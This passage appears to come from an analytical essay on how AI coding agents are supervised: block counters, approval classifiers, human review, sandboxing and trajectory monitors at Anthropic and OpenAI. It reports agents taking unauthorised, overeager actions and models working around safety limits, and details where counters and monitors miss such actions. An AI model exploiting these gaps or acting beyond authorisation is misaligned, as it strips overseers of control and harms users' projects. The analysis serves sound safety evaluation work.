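Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, including a dangerous action that the classifier wrongly allows. The counter therefore detects an agent that is stuck at one obstacle, whether the classifier is blocking a real danger or making a mistake.

The total counter runs for the whole session and resets only when it reaches 20. It counts blocks even when they are spread out, but it also grows with the length of the session. If each harmless action had a 0.4% chance of being blocked, a harmless session would have about a 0.3% chance of reaching 20 blocks within 2,500 actions and a 53% chance within 5,000. Neither counter weights blocks by severity, so a refused attempt to delete a database adds as much as a refused upload of a harmless script.

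The counters are also a weak test of whether a session as a whole is acceptable. Suppose 5% of an agent's reviewed actions are overeager and the classifier makes independent errors at Anthropic's published rates. Over 200 reviewed actions, the agent would attempt ten overeager ones, and the classifier would miss about two. It would block about nine actions in total, including one harmless action. The session would still reach either limit only about 2% of the time, because the blocks would be too scattered to reach one limit and too few to reach the other.

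A CUSUM rule designed for this case, with a cut-off of 6.9, would raise an alarm after three blocks within 11 actions or four within 70. The alarm would take about 100 actions on average, and the rule would stop fewer than 0.5% of harmless 200-action sessions. But the rule also assumes that blocks are independent, so three retries of one misunderstood command would count as strong evidence against the agent. To avoid this, it would have to count each blocked action once, however often the agent retried it.

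Claude Code needs a sensitive alarm less than it appears from these figures, because the classifier has already blocked most of the dangerous actions individually. A pause can only prevent later ones, including those the classifier would miss.

### How good is the person who takes over?

The value of the pause depends on the person who answers the prompt. Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command.

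The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), whereas auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, the testers refused only six. Adding their review to every action would therefore have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own code. Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands each side refused, and a reviewer can catch every dangerous command by refusing everything. Still, such a large gap makes it hard to regard routine human approval as a strong safeguard.

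Prompts after a pause may work better, because someone using auto mode sees few prompts and a run of blocks is a reason to look closely. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The experiment did not test prompts after a pause.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm and judged whether the user had asked for it. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have done different work, so the gap does not measure how much harm auto mode prevented.

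### Independent tests

On the ambiguous tasks, Ji and colleagues found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had. They checked 253 actions that changed something and found that auto mode allowed 81.0% of those that went beyond the user's authorisation (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Among the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones. The researchers attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to their tasks, which they designed as a stress test. An operator whose users often give vague instructions should expect a rate between the two.

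*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a problem that no threshold can fix. The same command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another, depending on the code it runs, but a classifier that reads only the command receives the same input in both cases. The paper's alternative, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records its effects. A language model then compares those effects with the user's request, and the system undoes the command if the model rejects it.

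The tests ran both approvers inside Claude Code with the same agent. SABER has 682 development tasks, each with a possible harm. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which a tool destroys a file and 102 matching tasks in which the tool is harmless.

| Measure | Auto mode | Caper |
|---|---|---|
| SABER tasks that ended in harm | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| Dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks that ended in harm | 62.7% | 6.9% |
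| Harmless YoloFS-Ext tasks with a wrongful block | 3.9% | 2.0% |

The classifier ran on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so these are not the error rates of Anthropic's own service. Wu and colleagues also built one of the benchmarks and the winning system. But the comparison used the same model and agent throughout, so the improvement came largely from replacing the command's text with a better proxy. Running a command in advance works only for effects that the system can contain and undo.

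Anthropic commissioned another test from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode. Repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent, so the result is better treated as zero successes in 72 scenarios, which is compatible with a true rate of about 4%. Little of the result can be due to auto mode, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it.

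### OpenAI's count rule

Codex runs most actions in a sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network. A separate reviewer agent considers only requests to go beyond the sandbox. When Anthropic launched auto mode, Willison (2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*) argued for sandboxing because a sandbox enforces its limits deterministically, while an AI-based check may vary.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the process with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions in tests.

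OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a stopping rule much like Claude Code's. Codex interrupts the current turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. Because the second limit counts only recent reviews, refusals spread thinly over a long turn do not trigger it. In the illustration, 50 reviews would cover about 700 actions. As in Claude Code, retries of the same request are not independent.

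### Judging the whole trajectory

Both count rules combine verdicts on single actions, so their counts stay at zero if every action passes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for such cases, which reads the trajectory as it develops and looks for signs that the model is working around a user's instruction or a safety limit. OpenAI had paused internal access to a model that could work for long periods, after it took actions that users had not wanted, and added the monitor before restoring access.

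An alarm pauses the session and alerts the user, who can inspect the actions and let the model continue. A false alarm therefore takes some of the user's time and attention but does not destroy the work. It may cause a long delay if the model is running overnight and nobody is there to respond.

The monitor's successive verdicts are strongly correlated, as with repeated looks at accumulating data. After a user resumes the session, the steps that caused the alarm are still in the trajectory and could trigger another pause. To avoid that, the monitor would need to take the user's decision into account or give less weight to the steps already reviewed. OpenAI has not explained how it handles this.

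OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It gave no numbers, and the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier actions. Because the test focused on known failures, it also provides little evidence about false alarms in ordinary work. OpenAI described the first version as deliberately conservative and said it was still reducing unnecessary interruptions.

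### Reviewing runs after they end

OpenAI also reviews its internal coding agents after they act. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, this review covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which OpenAI's safety and security teams examined. Many of these conversations came from deliberate tests by staff, and none triggered an alert of the highest severity.

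That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 trajectories. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 alerts would take about 333 hours to review, so human follow-up is practical even at this scale. The review comes too late to prevent the action, but reviewers can find recurring problems or collect cases for testing a faster monitor. OpenAI hopes a faster version could eventually check actions before they run.

The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If there were 20, for instance, a true miss rate of up to about 14% would be compatible with the monitor catching them all. Employees can report only what they notice, so the comparison cannot replace a random audit of trajectories that the monitor did not flag.

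### What the companies have not published

Neither company explains how it chose its thresholds. The threshold of three refusals in a row could have been calibrated or simply chosen for convenience. Claude Code's users cannot change its two limits, although false-positive rates vary with each user's settings and tasks. OpenAI has published no threshold for the trajectory monitor.

Both companies report rates for single actions, but not the share of acceptable sessions that their rules pause. An outsider cannot calculate this share without knowing how often agents retry and how strongly the verdicts on those retries are correlated.

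The effect of a pause on the outcome is also missing. Anthropic says that Claude usually finds another way after a block, and Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of its refusals. Neither finding shows what would have happened without the block, so neither gives the recovery and disruption rates needed to judge the intervention. Users' answers to permission prompts only partly substitute for these rates. An immediate approval suggests a false alarm, but Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, so approval is weak evidence that an action was safe.
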